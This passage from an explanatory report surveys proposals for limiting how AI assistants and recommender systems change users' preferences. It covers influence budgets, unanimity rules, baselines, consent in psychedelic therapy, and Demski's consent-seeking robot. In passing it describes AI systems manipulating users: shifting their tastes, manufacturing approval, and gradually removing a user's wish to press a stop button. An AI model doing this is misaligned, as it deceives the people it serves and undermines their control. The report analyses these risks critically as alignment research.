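Σ_t Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t.

B is the total budget for the whole period, and the second limit is meant to control the speed of change.

Suppose an assistant affects how much its user likes long articles, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without the assistant, the user would stay at 50. The developer checks once a month for a year, with a budget of B = 40 and a monthly limit of δ_max = 8. The numbers are invented, but they show what the two limits do:

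| What happens to the user's taste | Largest monthly gap | Total for the year | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 1 point every month | 12 | 78 | No |
| Jumps by 8 points and stays there | 8 | 96 | No |
| Jumps by 8 points, then the effect halves every month | 8 | 16 | Yes |
| 8 points above 50 one month, 8 below the next, then back to 50 | 8 | 16 | Yes |
| Rises by 3 points at once and stays there | 3 | 36 | Yes |

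The second limit caps the distance from the baseline at each check, which doesn't really control speed. The assistant may swing the user's preferences by 16 points between two checks but may not move them by one point a month for a year. To limit speed, the developer would also have to cap how much the preferences change between checks.

The total also grows for as long as an effect lasts, so a good teacher whose pupils still love reading a year later uses more of the budget than a manipulator whose effect wears off in weeks. Counting duration this way may be reasonable if the main worry is permanent change, but it makes the budget a poor measure of harm.

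The formula also misses some influence because it compares only expected preferences. If an assistant is equally likely to make its user love long articles or hate them, the expected preference can stay at 50, and the assistant has used none of its budget. The strict ban on influence would rule this out because it compares all the probabilities. A developer could use the same comparison for the budget, but would then have to estimate much more than an average.

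### Acting only where every self agrees

The other approaches all need someone to decide whose preferences count, or how much change is too much. Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that avoids both decisions. The AI may act only if every version of the person that it could bring about would consider the result at least as good as inaction. Write EU_θ(π) for the expected total score of policy π when the single cognitive state θ judges every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

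EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ.

Among the policies that pass, the AI chooses one that it can't improve for one self without making it worse for another. The rule never adds one self's points to another's, so their points don't need to be on the same scale.

The rule works well for Taylor, who can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The AI can persuade Taylor to do either, and Taylor would then prefer that career. But every version of Taylor thinks staying undecided is worst, so the AI may encourage either career, though the rule gives it no way to choose between them.

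For Bob, the rule permits only inaction. Over ten steps, even a single exposure to conspiracy theories lowers the original Bob's total from 100 to −10, so he vetoes every policy that includes one. The same happens whenever even one reachable self ranks inaction above every other policy, because that self vetoes all the others. The more reachable selves there are, the more likely it is that one of them will object.

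Some of these vetoes belong to possible selves who will never exist, because a self counts as reachable if any policy could produce it, even one the AI would never follow. Suppose an assistant could turn its user into someone who thinks machines should never give advice. Even if the assistant would never do this, that possible self can veto all its advice. Counting only selves that could arise through acceptable influence would remove such vetoes, but someone would then have to decide which influence is acceptable.

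Requiring unanimity can also allow too much. In another example from the paper, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three units and drinks two. All his possible selves prefer two units to one, so the rule permits the AI to frighten him. His own score then falls from −1 to −5, because he is now anxious and still short of his target. Each self compares the two outcomes by its own standard, and neither comparison accounts for the change into the more anxious self. Carroll and colleagues mark this case as hard to assess.

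The five objectives lead to different behaviour in four of the main examples:

| Objective | Bob | Derek | News site | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences he or she would have had anyway | Leave him alone | Push him to write | Always show clickbait | Leave her on the couch |
| No departure from the baseline | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Show news | Leave her on the couch |
| One step ahead | Leave him alone, unless he is already a conspiracy theorist | Push him to write | Show clickbait while the reader is trusting | Leave her on the couch, but keep nudging her once she is energised |
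| One privileged self | Depends on the self | Depends on the self | Depends on the self | Depends on the self |
| Agreement of all reachable selves | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Show news | Leave her on the couch |

The news site shows news by default, so the ban on influence and the unanimity rule both lead to inaction in all four cases. Inaction avoids the harm to Bob and Derek, but it also never helps Diana. Kanwal and Tran expect the unanimity rule to often lead to inaction in real situations too. That may be acceptable for a nonessential recommender, but a tutor or therapist that does nothing is useless.

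### What would have happened otherwise

Most of these proposals compare the AI's effect with a baseline, which assumes there is a fact about how someone would have developed without the AI. This assumption can be hard to make sense of for a system people use every day. If an assistant did nothing for a year, its owner would replace it, probably with another AI, and the owner's "natural" development would then include the replacement's effects. If the replacement were manipulative, an assistant required to stay close to the baseline would have an incentive to manipulate its owner in the same way.

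For recommender systems, researchers have to choose a substitute for inaction. Carroll and colleagues' ideal baseline is how preferences would develop in someone who could take in all the available content. No such person exists, so they use random recommendations as an approximation. In their simulation, random recommendations also changed users' tastes, in the opposite direction from the unpenalised systems. A system that stays close to this baseline therefore still moves people's tastes towards where random recommendations would have taken them.

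Even a well-defined baseline can be a bad one. Kanwal and Tran admit that a comparison with no intervention is not enough where people's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence. Suppose a swindler is gradually persuading a lonely man that money doesn't matter and his new friend deserves all of it. Without the AI, the swindler would succeed, so if the AI warns the man and he keeps his old values, it has moved him away from the baseline. A strict limit on such changes would prevent the warning, even if he had asked for protection. If the swindler lost interest, an AI rewarded for keeping the man close to the baseline might have to finish persuading him.

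A penalty on distance from the baseline also depends only on how far a person's preferences move, not in which direction. If a conversation about the history of philosophy and a month of flattery change what someone cares about by the same amount, they receive the same penalty. The AI then has a reason to avoid philosophy even with people who would be glad to have had the conversation.

Comparing the AI only with a version of itself that pauses briefly can soften these problems. If the assistant froze for one minute, its owner wouldn't replace it, and the lonely man's values would hardly change. The AI could therefore warn him without moving him far from this baseline. But the baseline now moves as the person's values change, so slow influence can add up. A limit of 0.01 points a minute would permit a change of 4.8 points in an eight-hour day, and the next day would start from there.

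Developers can also choose a better baseline than inaction. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for education it could be a human tutor. An AI tutor would then not be penalized for making pupils curious if a human tutor would have done the same. This makes sense for schools, where people broadly know what good teaching looks like. But it works because someone has already judged which influence is good, and for political opinions or religious faith there may be no tutor everyone would accept.

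A flawed baseline does less harm when it is used to flag cases for investigation than when it is used as a training objective. Carroll and colleagues propose investigating large departures from the baseline without assuming that all of them are harmful. If an assistant has made thousands of people care less about money, an investigator can ask whether it did so by flattering them or by protecting them from something worse. An AI trained to minimise departures from the baseline would avoid the protection as well as the flattery.

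Developers could also exempt changes that people ask for, which would allow the philosophy lesson and the protection from the swindler. But an assistant that can change what people want can also change what they ask for, so developers would need to test whether the request was the person's own.

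## Whether a person can consent to a change in their own values

Doctors use informed consent to check that a decision about treatment is the patient's own. Patients give informed consent when they are competent, understand the proposed treatment and its probable effects, and agree to it voluntarily. Some treatments also change what the patient values, and medical ethicists disagree about whether anyone can give informed consent to such a change.

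### What medical consent requires

Consent permits someone to do what would otherwise be wrong. A surgeon who operates on a patient without it commits battery. Consent also covers only what the patient agreed to, so a surgeon who notices an infected appendix during another operation may not simply take it out.

Outside medicine, people can consent while knowing very little. Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, gives the example of a guest who orders champagne at a club without asking the price and still has to pay for it. Medicine sets a higher bar because patients are vulnerable and doctors know far more than they do. Besides the agreement itself, there are four conditions, and a treatment that changes values puts some under more strain than others:

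| Condition | What it means | What a change of values does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The patient can take in the facts and reach a decision | Usually nothing beforehand, though a drug may impair it during treatment |
| Disclosure | The doctor tells the patient what matters for the decision | The doctor can list possible changes but can't say which will happen |
| Understanding | The patient grasps the treatment and its likely consequences | The patient may be unable to imagine caring about different things |
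| Voluntariness | Nobody forces or manipulates the patient | The patient may become suggestible, or lose the wish to stop |

Some ethicists think that nobody is competent to consent to a change in their own values. Villiger (2024), in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, objects that a sensible standard of competence must count most adults as competent most of the time, so the problem is one of understanding rather than competence.

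Patients can consent to a treatment without knowing every detail, such as the width of the needle, but they have to know if it might make them infertile, because that could change their decision. For the same reason, they clearly have to know if it might change their values.

Jacobs separates two purposes of informed consent. It prevents doctors from treating people without permission, and it helps patients choose what fits their values. A Jehovah's Witness who agrees to an operation without realising that it involves a blood transfusion has chosen something that badly violates her values, even though she signed the form. Patients can also give informed consent to something that goes against their values, such as an abortion they believe is wrong, provided they see the conflict.

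### Choosing to become someone different

The philosopher L. A. Paul, in a 2014 book, explains why a person may be unable to understand a change in their own values before it happens. Some experiences are epistemically transformative, meaning a person can learn what they are like only by having them. Tasting a durian, a tropical fruit, is a trivial example. Some are personally transformative because they change what someone cares about most, or what it is like to be that person. Paul reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences that are both.

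Paul's best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. A vegan who loves sunbathing and receives this offer can't imagine how life as a vampire would feel, and knows that sunlight and vegetables would become repulsive afterwards. Having a first child is an everyday example. Parents often report that no amount of babysitting prepared them for it, and many come to care less about things that used to matter a great deal to them.

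The usual way to decide under uncertainty is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results:

EV = Σ_o p(o) · v(o).

A patient choosing between two knee operations doesn't know which outcome will occur, but can roughly judge how good each would be. If an outcome is epistemically transformative, the person choosing doesn't know how good it would be. If it is also personally transformative, it changes the person's values, so they could judge it by their old values or their new ones. Suppose a woman would now rate life with a child at 40 and life without one at 60, but as a mother would rate them at 90 and 30. Even if she somehow learned all four numbers, she still wouldn't know which pair to use.

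She could ask other people instead. Surveys might show that parents are happier, or that no vampire regrets becoming one. Paul thinks that someone who doesn't want children but has one because of such data has let experts make a very personal decision. Jacobs adds that the vampires' lack of regret is less reassuring than it seems, because she is also deciding whether to become someone with a vampire's values.

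Paul probably overstates how little people can know in advance about becoming a parent. They can watch friends do it, and Villiger points out that most people have already lost sleep, looked after someone and loved someone. A psychedelic session may be a better example of an experience people can't know in advance, because little in ordinary life resembles it.

### A session that may change what the patient wants

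In psychedelic-assisted therapy, a patient takes a drug such as psilocybin, the active substance in "magic mushrooms", with a therapist present and with conversations before and after. It may soon be an ordinary treatment. On 2 November, Psychedelic Alpha's *Usona Files Psilocybin for Depression NDA as Race With Compass Tightens* (2026) reported that the nonprofit Usona Institute had completed its application to the FDA, the American drug regulator, to use psilocybin for major depression. A week later, Compass Pathways completed one for depression that has resisted other treatments (Kuntz, 2026, *NDA Submission Complete*). The two are competing for the first FDA approval of a psychedelic (Parrish, 2026, *Will the first approved psychedelic become a blockbuster?*).

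Any relief from depression can change a person's outlook, but some of the changes Jacobs collects have little to do with the illness. Some patients became vegetarians. Participants in a trial for smokers smoked an average of 18 cigarettes a day and had tried seven times to quit, yet those who succeeded often said afterwards that quitting was one of the treatment's least important benefits. In an early pooled analysis of psilocybin studies, 18 per cent of participants reported that their values had changed for the better and 5 per cent that they had changed for the worse. In the same analysis, 25 per cent reported that their relationships with other people had changed for the better and 7 per cent for the worse.

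Jacobs calls this evidence preliminary and argues from it as follows:

1. Informed consent requires patients to understand whatever could reasonably affect their decision.
2. A possible change in their own values is such a thing.
3. Patients can't understand that change until they have undergone it.
4. They therefore can't work out beforehand whether the treatment fits their values.

Other ethicists have proposed telling patients that they may lose their sense of self or become more spiritual, and letting them talk to former patients. Jacobs supports both ideas and thinks patients prepared this way know enough to authorize the treatment. Talking to former patients reduces the uncertainty, but patients still can't see the treatment as the person they might become would see it.

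Jacobs does not conclude that doctors should refuse to offer the therapy. Doctors treat unconscious people without informed consent, and people marry without knowing what they are getting into. Jacobs wants doctors to admit that the patient is taking a leap of faith, perhaps call the decision a "reflective commitment", and warn patients that the complaint they came in with may later seem minor.

One could object that patients who know the treatment may change their values in unpredictable ways have understood the relevant fact. Jacobs answers that no doctor would accept such a gap in understanding for any other treatment. This seems to overlook early drug trials, in which patients also agree to risks that nobody can yet describe. But the objection only shows that patients can knowingly accept the risk, not that they can tell whether the result will suit them, which Jacobs denies.

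### Whether wanting to leave a bad state is enough

Villiger argues that many patients can tell whether a change would improve their lives, because they know how bad their present state is. Paul discussed a saxophonist, blind from birth, whose music and way of life depend on his blindness. An operation to give him sight might improve his life or destroy what he loves about it, and he can't tell which. Someone with severe depression has no such attachment to the way things are. Villiger compares this patient to a transgender person for whom staying as they are almost certainly means unhappiness. That person can't foresee life after transition but knows what they want to get away from.

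A little arithmetic shows why this can be enough. Let S be how good the patient considers their present life, and let G and B be the values of a good and a bad result, with probabilities p and q. If nothing changes otherwise, the treatment is a good bet when

p · (G − S) > q · (S − B).

Suppose a patient rates their life at 10 out of 100, would reach 50 if the treatment worked, and would fall to 0 if it went badly. Villiger cites a pooled analysis in which 57 per cent of patients responded to the treatment. With p = 0.57, the left side is 22.8. The right side can't be more than 0.43 × 10 = 4.3, so the patient doesn't need to know how likely a bad result is. Someone content with a life at 80, who could rise to 90 or fall to 0 at the same odds, has 5.7 on the left and up to 34.4 on the right, and would need to know a lot more. (Apart from the 57 per cent, the numbers are invented.)

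The calculation assumes that things can't get much worse for the patient. Villiger cites two groups of studies in which only 0.9 per cent of participants had negative symptoms after their sessions, and reviews that found no serious lasting harm from the drug. But Jacobs mentions that three participants in one trial for treatment-resistant depression showed suicidal behaviour, possibly because their hopes had been disappointed. Villiger limits the argument to carefully supervised treatment of the kinds of patients in the trials, which did not include people with psychotic or bipolar disorders.

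The argument is strongest for relief from depression, which patients wanted before the treatment and can still recognise afterwards. It is weaker for the treatment's other effects. Villiger also supports the argument with the finding that, months later, an average of 76 per cent of participants ranked the session among the most meaningful experiences of their lives, but the session may have changed their idea of what is meaningful. A low rate of symptoms also does not rule out a change in values that the patient would have objected to beforehand.

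Villiger accepts a limit of this kind for the smokers. They may not have been able to give informed consent, because most of them were probably not desperate to escape their lives as smokers and they misjudged what the treatment would mean to them. Most users of an AI assistant have even less to escape from. Villiger's argument could apply to a person with crippling anxiety who asks a therapy chatbot for help, but not to someone who wants help with their email. If the assistant gradually changes what the email user cares about, that user is in the same position as the saxophonist.

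Kious, Peterson and McGuire reject the idea that psychedelics are a special case. According to *A Transformative Trip?* (Neitzke-Spruill, Beit and colleagues, 2024), Kious and colleagues question whether a psychedelic session changes people any more than other common medical experiences do, and argue that patients could give valid consent even if it did. A reasonable patient may decide that former patients' accounts and the figures on side effects are enough, even if the experience itself remains mysterious. This is a good argument that patients can validly give permission. But the comparison with other treatments doesn't settle Jacobs's worry about whether the treatment suits the patient, since it might equally mean that patients often consent to life-changing treatment without knowing whether it suits them.

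### One session or many later choices

Villiger and Jacobs both treat a psychedelic session as a sudden event. People who start a new relationship or ordinary psychotherapy change gradually and can stop along the way, but patients can't leave a psychedelic session halfway through. Villiger also thinks the session's effects are hard to undo.

Caporuscio doubts that the drug session itself causes most of the change. *Transient or transformative?* (2026), a paper in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, divides the change into two steps. The drug gives patients a new way of seeing things, but they usually have to act on it afterwards, while sober, for the change to last. In *The trip is not the transformation* (2026), Caporuscio compares this to falling in love, which takes a first conversation, a dinner and a decision to call again. The evidence includes a study of people who went on retreats to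 take ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew from South America. They described deep inner change, but their friends and families saw less of it. Other people report new values but return to their old habits within weeks.

If Caporuscio is right, the patient who signs the consent form is similar enough to the one who later decides how to live for the consent to be valid, and the patient can still reject the insight after the psychedelic session. The argument works well for someone who comes home inspired to meditate and has to get up early every morning to do it. It works less well if the session has removed a desire. Someone who has lost interest in alcohol will find it easy to choose not to drink once the drug has worn off. The later choices are also less independent than they look if, as Villiger reports, psychedelics leave people more suggestible for some time afterwards.

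Caporuscio's argument is still useful for judging AI systems because it focuses on whether the person can turn back at each later step, rather than on a single signature. An assistant that changes someone over two years gives them many opportunities to object, but it is present at every one, whereas the drug has left the patient's body by the next day.

### What retreat participants report

Neitzke-Spruill and colleagues asked people who had been through the experience. Between June and October 2023 they interviewed 26 people who had attended at least one psychedelic retreat, mostly to take ayahuasca or psilocybin. The participants were between 30 and 79 years old, 20 of them were women, and half had been to more than one retreat. Most wanted personal development, and 19 also hoped to treat a problem such as depression, trauma or addiction. The researchers then searched the transcripts for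 signs of both kinds of change that Paul describes:

| Reported change | Number of the 26 participants |
|---|---|
| Insight that seemed unavailable otherwise | 20 |
| Behaviour | 19 |
| Desires | 18 |
| Values | 13 |
| Identity | 12 |
| Beliefs | 10 |
| At least one of the five personal changes | 25 |

The last row makes personal transformation look more common than it probably is, since one new habit was enough to count. One participant, for example, described herself as the same person with different habits. "Values" also included people who said they had become clearer about values they already held. But some changes were large. A participant who had been drinking since she was 17, and used to think she could never give up alcohol, said it had become irrelevant to her.

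Twenty-one participants felt they had been able to make an informed decision, having read books and studies, listened to podcasts or questioned the organisers. This is some evidence that people don't feel caught off guard by what happens to them. One woman had two bad trips after the retreat leader urged her to "go deeper", and she came home more confrontational and, in her words, more "cold-hearted". She did not welcome these changes, but she still thought her research had prepared her to decide.

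The study can't show that these people understood what they were choosing. The researchers interviewed them only afterwards, so participants judged whether their decision was informed after it had already changed them. The participants had also chosen to go on a retreat and then volunteered to talk about it, and the researchers found some of them through their own contacts. One of the interviewers, McGuire, had already joined Kious and Peterson in defending the possibility of consent. A better test would be to ask people beforehand what they expect to care about in a year, then compare their predictions with what they care about when the year is over.

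### Agreement before, during and after

Someone who agrees to a change in their values may not understand what they are agreeing to, and if they approve of it afterwards, that may be because the change altered their judgment. Jacobs quotes two writers on psychoanalysis who compare deep therapy to religious conversion. People may imagine that they could return to their old selves if they disliked the result, but after a conversion "it is too late to go back" because they no longer want to.

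Approval afterwards can still be evidence, as long as a bad change would have made it less likely. Suppose an observer thinks a particular change is as likely to be bad as good. If 90 per cent of people approve after a good change and 30 per cent after a bad one, then learning that someone approves raises the probability that the change was good to

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75 per cent.

Suppose a change in a person's values is as likely to be bad as good. If everyone approves of the change afterwards, as the vampires do in L. A. Paul's thought experiment, their approval leaves the probability that it was good at 50 per cent. Psychedelics don't always produce approval, since one woman who took them disliked becoming cold-hearted, so asking people afterwards is somewhat useful. It would be less useful if an AI system had learned to produce approval, because approval would then be about as common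 after bad changes as after good ones.

Requiring agreement both before and after the change seems safer, and it rules out some clear wrongs, such as turning someone into a vampire against their will, even if they would be happy as one. But it also rules out some good changes, such as sending an unwilling teenager to piano lessons that they may be grateful for at thirty. The rule also offers little protection from an influence that can produce both agreements. An AI assistant could describe a change attractively to get permission, then carry it out so thoroughly that the person is pleased with it.

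Sometimes what a person wants during the change matters most. In drug-assisted therapy, a therapist may hold a frightened patient's hand, but patients on the drug may want touch they had refused earlier, or refuse touch they had agreed to. Jacobs reports that some underground practitioners ask both before giving the drug and during its effects, and touch the patient only if both answers are yes. This rule is sensible because leaving someone untouched seldom does them serious harm. When doing nothing is harmful, requiring unanimity can be wrong, as it was in Diana's case, where it left her on the couch with her phone.

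### Promises that bind a later self

In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. When he does beg, they tie him tighter. Hardly anyone thinks they wrong him by following the wishes he had before the song instead of those he has while hearing it.

Ulysses' order to be tied to the mast has several things in its favour. He knows what the song will do to him, the effect will pass, and he will be glad of the ropes afterwards. Alice's request that her assistant refuse to order unhealthy food is similar if she has had such cravings many times. She would then know what it is like both to have the craving and to be free of it, which is the kind of knowledge Paul's vegan lacks.

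A commitment is much harder to defend if the change is permanent and unfamiliar. Suppose a man in his twenties tells his assistant never to let him become religious, and to ignore any later request to drop the rule. At fifty, after his wife's death, he wants to read about faith. When he made the rule, he knew as little about being a religious widower as a childless person knows about being a parent. Holding him to the rule would repeat the mistake of serving Charlie's old ways of thinking because Charlie once approved of them.

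A person may have more reason to restrict his future choices if he expects somebody to push him to change his values. One thought experiment offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him one per cent more like a murderer. He could do a lot of good with the money, and one per cent seems harmless. But the pill makes him slightly less reluctant to take the next one, and each further pill does the same. Before taking the first pill, he could sign a contract that forbids him to take a second. He might later want to break the contract, but that wish would come from the change the contract was meant to limit.

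It also matters what others must do to honour the commitment. "Don't bring me cigarettes, even if I ask" leaves the person free to walk to the shop. "Keep treating me, even if I beg you to stop" authorises force against someone who is refusing at that moment, whereas medicine normally lets patients withdraw consent at any time. An assistant that declines to help is closer to a friend who won't bring cigarettes, at least while its owner can get the same help elsewhere. If the assistant controls the shopping, the money and the front door, declining to help comes close to locking its owner in.

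A commitment could have an end date, or the person who made it could be allowed to cancel it after a waiting period of, say, a month. Odysseus, for example, needed the ropes only until his ship had passed the Sirens' island. If the commitment concerned an AI assistant, the waiting period would protect the person only if the assistant stayed out of the decision, because a month would give it plenty of time to persuade them that the commitment was unnecessary. The person might have to spend that month without the assistant, or discuss the decision with someone who doesn't use it.

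### Changes a person can steer

Ammann, who works on AI alignment, judges the legitimacy of a value change more by how it happens than by whether anyone agreed to the result. Just as an election can be legitimate even if a bad candidate wins, a change in values can be legitimate whether or not the new values are good. This avoids having to decide whose values should be used to judge the new ones. Ammann proposes that the change is legitimate to the extent that the person directs it and can slow, stop or redirect it.

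Three people who come to love jazz illustrate the idea. Daniel is bored by jazz but suspects that he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks, goes to concerts and gradually comes to love it. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members worship jazz. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system starts showing them videos about it, and some weeks later they are obsessed. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate but not Elsa's. Finley's has features of both. Nobody coerced them, but they weren't looking for anything, and the system may have used their weakness for easy rewards to keep them watching.

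Daniel can't give fully informed consent to loving jazz, because he can't know beforehand what it is like. But he has an inkling that there is something worth finding, which the philosopher Agnes Callard calls a proleptic reason, and he can check that inkling against each new concert. Patients in Caporuscio's two-step account can do something similar after the session.

There are several cases that the account doesn't handle easily:

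- Someone may choose a change that they can't stop halfway. One reader of Ammann's proposal compares this to a rope bridge on which it is dangerous to turn back. A psychedelic session is such a bridge, and it seems wrong to call it illegitimate if the person chose it freely and would choose it again.
- Antidepressants may change what people care about without giving them any new reasons. Patients can usually stop taking them, but they don't steer the change the way Daniel does.
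- Parents and teachers shape children who can't yet direct much themselves. Ammann lists this as a subject for future work.
- A magic button would make everyone on Earth peaceful. Ammann's account forbids pressing it, since those affected would have no say in the change. Ammann accepts the cost, because giving up the standard could permit something much worse.

The account has another weakness that matters for AI. The freedom to stop protects people only while they might want to use it. An assistant could show its user a stop button every day while gradually removing any wish to press it, and every step would look self-directed. Ammann worries about an assistant that makes its user's tastes easier to predict by narrowing them until the user always asks for a burger and fries. Each order is voluntary, and the user can ask for something else at any time. Ammann would probably answer that such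 an assistant exploits the user's psychology, as the cult exploits Elsa's. That may be right, but then the account depends on a theory of exploitation, which proved hard to provide in accounts of manipulation in advertising.

Ammann also says that, by the same standard, an AI should not prevent legitimate changes. If an assistant hid every mention of jazz from Daniel to preserve the tastes he had when he bought it, it would wrong him too. A lack of consent doesn't easily explain this wrong, because nothing in him has changed that would have required his permission.

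### Preferences about how preferences may change

Franklin and colleagues distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation, but leave the exact criteria to future research. They consider meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences, essential to any ethics of preference change. An assistant could then ask its user which changes they would welcome and which methods they accept, without first deciding which changes are good. A user might accept arguments but not flattery, or want help becoming more patient but not more ambitious.

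Franklin and colleagues also collect general guidance from other writers, one of whom holds that subliminal influence is wrong because it leaves people unable to understand why they have the preference it produced. On this view, learning and deliberate work on one's own character are acceptable, while manipulation and induced addiction are not. Franklin and colleagues conclude that people have good reason to prefer methods that aren't manipulative, serve their interests and help them towards their own goals. The last condition works for a smoker who wants to quit, but it is less useful if treatment changes the smoker's goals, because it doesn't settle which goals the treatment should have served.

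One might try to avoid such problems by asking what a person would want with full information, no pressure and plenty of time to think. Franklin and colleagues point out that the choice of these conditions is itself a meta-preference. Some people trust what they want after a week of calm reflection, and others feel that their real preferences appear in emotional moments. One retreat participant said that her identity hadn't changed in the experience but had "been revealed". If she is right, her sober self was the less reliable judge, and an assistant that always deferred to her calm, well-informed self would be imposing someone else's idea of who she really is.

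Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Someone may vaguely wish they liked opera but deeply enjoy pop music. An assistant that acted on every such wish would play them opera instead of the music they enjoy.

Meta-preferences can also change, and an assistant can influence them, as in Alice's case. Asking a person about them therefore has the same problem as asking about any other preference, because early answers may be out of date and later ones may partly result from the assistant's influence.

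## Formal models of consent to preference change

To respect its user's consent, an assistant needs some way to tell whether the user has consented. In 2019 the AI alignment researcher Demski sketched a rule under which an AI acts only when it is confident that a person wants the action and understands its consequences. The rule applies to actions in general, so if an action would change the person's preferences, the person would have to understand and want that change like any other consequence.

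### A robot that waits for permission

Demski uses a thought experiment to separate consent from getting what one wants. In it, a golem's life is so miserable that it would rather be dead, but it hides this from itself and sincerely says that it loves life. It might eventually realise the truth, though not for a long time. An AI that serves the golem's real preferences has a reason to kill it, while an AI that needs the golem's consent leaves it alone. The second AI may talk with the golem about what the golem wants, but may not set out to convince it that it wants to die.

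Demski then imagines buying a household robot that follows the rule. At first it only watches. Watching also needs consent, but the packaging prominently warned of it, so the robot assumes that its owner knows and doesn't mind. It takes commands once it is confident that the owner has read the instructions, which recommend first giving it permission to discuss what commands mean. Without that permission, it often does nothing and doesn't explain why. Even with permission, the robot won't probe for private details, however useful they might be, because an owner who agrees to talk about chores doesn't expect such questions.

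The robot infers much of this consent. If an owner asks for coffee without mentioning cream, a robot that knows they take it can reasonably add some. Requiring explicit consent for everything would, taken strictly, mean approving every movement of the robot's arm. An explicit yes isn't always enough either, since people who agree under threat haven't consented. One reader of the proposal adds the example of website notices that treat continued browsing as agreement to terms nobody reads. Explicit consent does reduce misunderstandings, so people often insist on it when the stakes are high, as they presumably would be for a lasting change in the owner's values.

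Nobody understands all the consequences of an action they consent to. If the robot goes out for bananas, the air it disturbs may eventually change which cities hurricanes hit, but its owner can still consent to the errand. If the robot chose its steps to set off hurricanes that wreck the economy, the owner would have to agree to that separately. Both trips can change the weather a great deal, so the size of the change doesn't distinguish them. Demski compares the problem of distinguishing them to that of designing an impact measure, which should penalise an AI for important side effects and ignore the rest.

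Medicine requires that patients know whatever could change their decision, and the same rule helps here. The robot must tell the owner about any effect that it can foresee and that might lead the owner to call off the trip. On an ordinary trip, neither can tell which city will suffer, so there is nothing to report. The rule is harder to apply when the effect is on the owner, because whether it could change the decision depends on whether the owner's present or later self is deciding. Someone who hears today that they will soon enjoy flattery may be alarmed, but the same news may not bother them a month later.

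Another reader asked why an AI should treat autonomy separately. An AI that had learned people's values properly would respect their autonomy if they valued it, and if they didn't, why impose it on them? Demski answered that consent is a safeguard in case the AI has learned their values badly. Such an AI may do best by its own standard if it manipulates people, but this usually involves fooling them, which the consent rule forbids. Demski is much less worried if people understand a manipulation of their values and agree to it without pressure from the AI.

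A third reader thought that informed consent might be easier for a machine to learn than human values as a whole, but objected that an AI with a rough idea of consent would have no reason to improve it, whereas an AI that is somewhat willing to accept correction would have a reason to become more willing, because people would prefer that.

Demski concedes that under the proposal, the AI still has the difficult task of inferring what people want. It also has to infer what they believe, to know whether they are informed. The rule gives little guidance on those who can't consent, and a robot that strictly respected babies' autonomy couldn't change their nappies. Actions that affect the whole future would seem to need everybody's agreement, which no one could get.

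### Four tests of approval

The dynamic-reward model can make "wants" and "understands" more precise. Suppose an AI is considering a plan π that would take a person from their present cognitive state, θ_0, to another state, θ_π, by the time it ends. As before, EU_θ(π) is the plan's expected total score when state θ judges every step. To represent understanding, assume that this total rests on an accurate forecast, including a forecast of the person's own preferences. One could then require any of the following:

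- The earlier self approves: EU_θ0(π) ≥ EU_θ0(π_noop).
- The later self approves: EU_θπ(π) ≥ EU_θπ(π_noop).
- Both approve.
- Every reachable self approves, which is the unanimity rule.

Carroll and colleagues find two of these tests in the debate about nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. Paul and Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Pettigrew replies that the nudge may have manipulated that judgement, and requires agreement both before and after. The unanimity rule extends Pettigrew's idea to plans with many steps.

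The table applies the tests to Bob, Derek and Diana, and to Daniel, who in this version asks a tutor to help him enjoy jazz. The table is original to this report and based on the earlier examples, except that the bottom row's results for Bob, Derek and Diana come from Carroll and colleagues' paper.

| Who has to approve | Show Bob conspiracy theories | Push Derek to write | Nudge Diana to exercise | Give Daniel jazz lessons |
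|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier self | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Later self | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Both | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Every reachable self | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed only if no possible Daniel objects |

The later-self test permits the clearest case of manipulation in the table, because the converted Bob judges it. Some economists call a big decision "self-justifying" if the person doesn't regret it once their preferences have adjusted to it. By that standard, converting Bob is self-justifying, but so is leaving him alone, because the original Bob wouldn't regret that either. Derek has no self-justifying option, because he will regret either never having written or having become a poet.

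The later self's answer also depends on when someone asks. If the system stops one step before the end of a ten-step plan, Bob has turned back into his original self and rejects the plan, by −890 to 100. Pausing before asking therefore protects him. But Derek apparently regains his ambition once his assistant stops urging him on, so after a pause he approves of years he hated while living through them. His earlier self approves too, so the plan passes the test that requires approval from both selves. The unanimity rule still forbids it because that rule also requires approval from the unhappy poet he was during those years.

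Requiring the earlier self's approval protects Bob, but it also stops Diana's trainer and any teacher whose pupil doesn't want to be there. Requiring the later self's approval as well can only rule out more changes. The unanimity rule may even stop lessons that the pupil asked for, because a possible version of Daniel who despises jazz could veto them.

Even so, some manipulation passes all four tests. For example, an AI might frighten a man into drinking more water. This passes because every version of him approves of the result, and the tests don't measure what he thinks of being frightened.

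The tests also measure whether someone would approve, not whether they have consented. A patient may refuse a treatment that fits their values, and the doctor has to accept the refusal. If an AI acted whenever the earlier self's total was higher, it would be treating its own prediction as permission. Under Demski's rule, a high total could be a reason to propose a plan, but the robot would still have to wait until its owner actually wanted the plan.

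### Scoring the change itself

The model has no obvious way to represent the frightened man's objection. Its reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), scores what the AI does and what happens in the outside world, but not the person's change from one cognitive state to another, which Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation. In the model, a person can object to influence only indirectly, by giving low scores to the actions that cause it, as Bob does with a score of −100.

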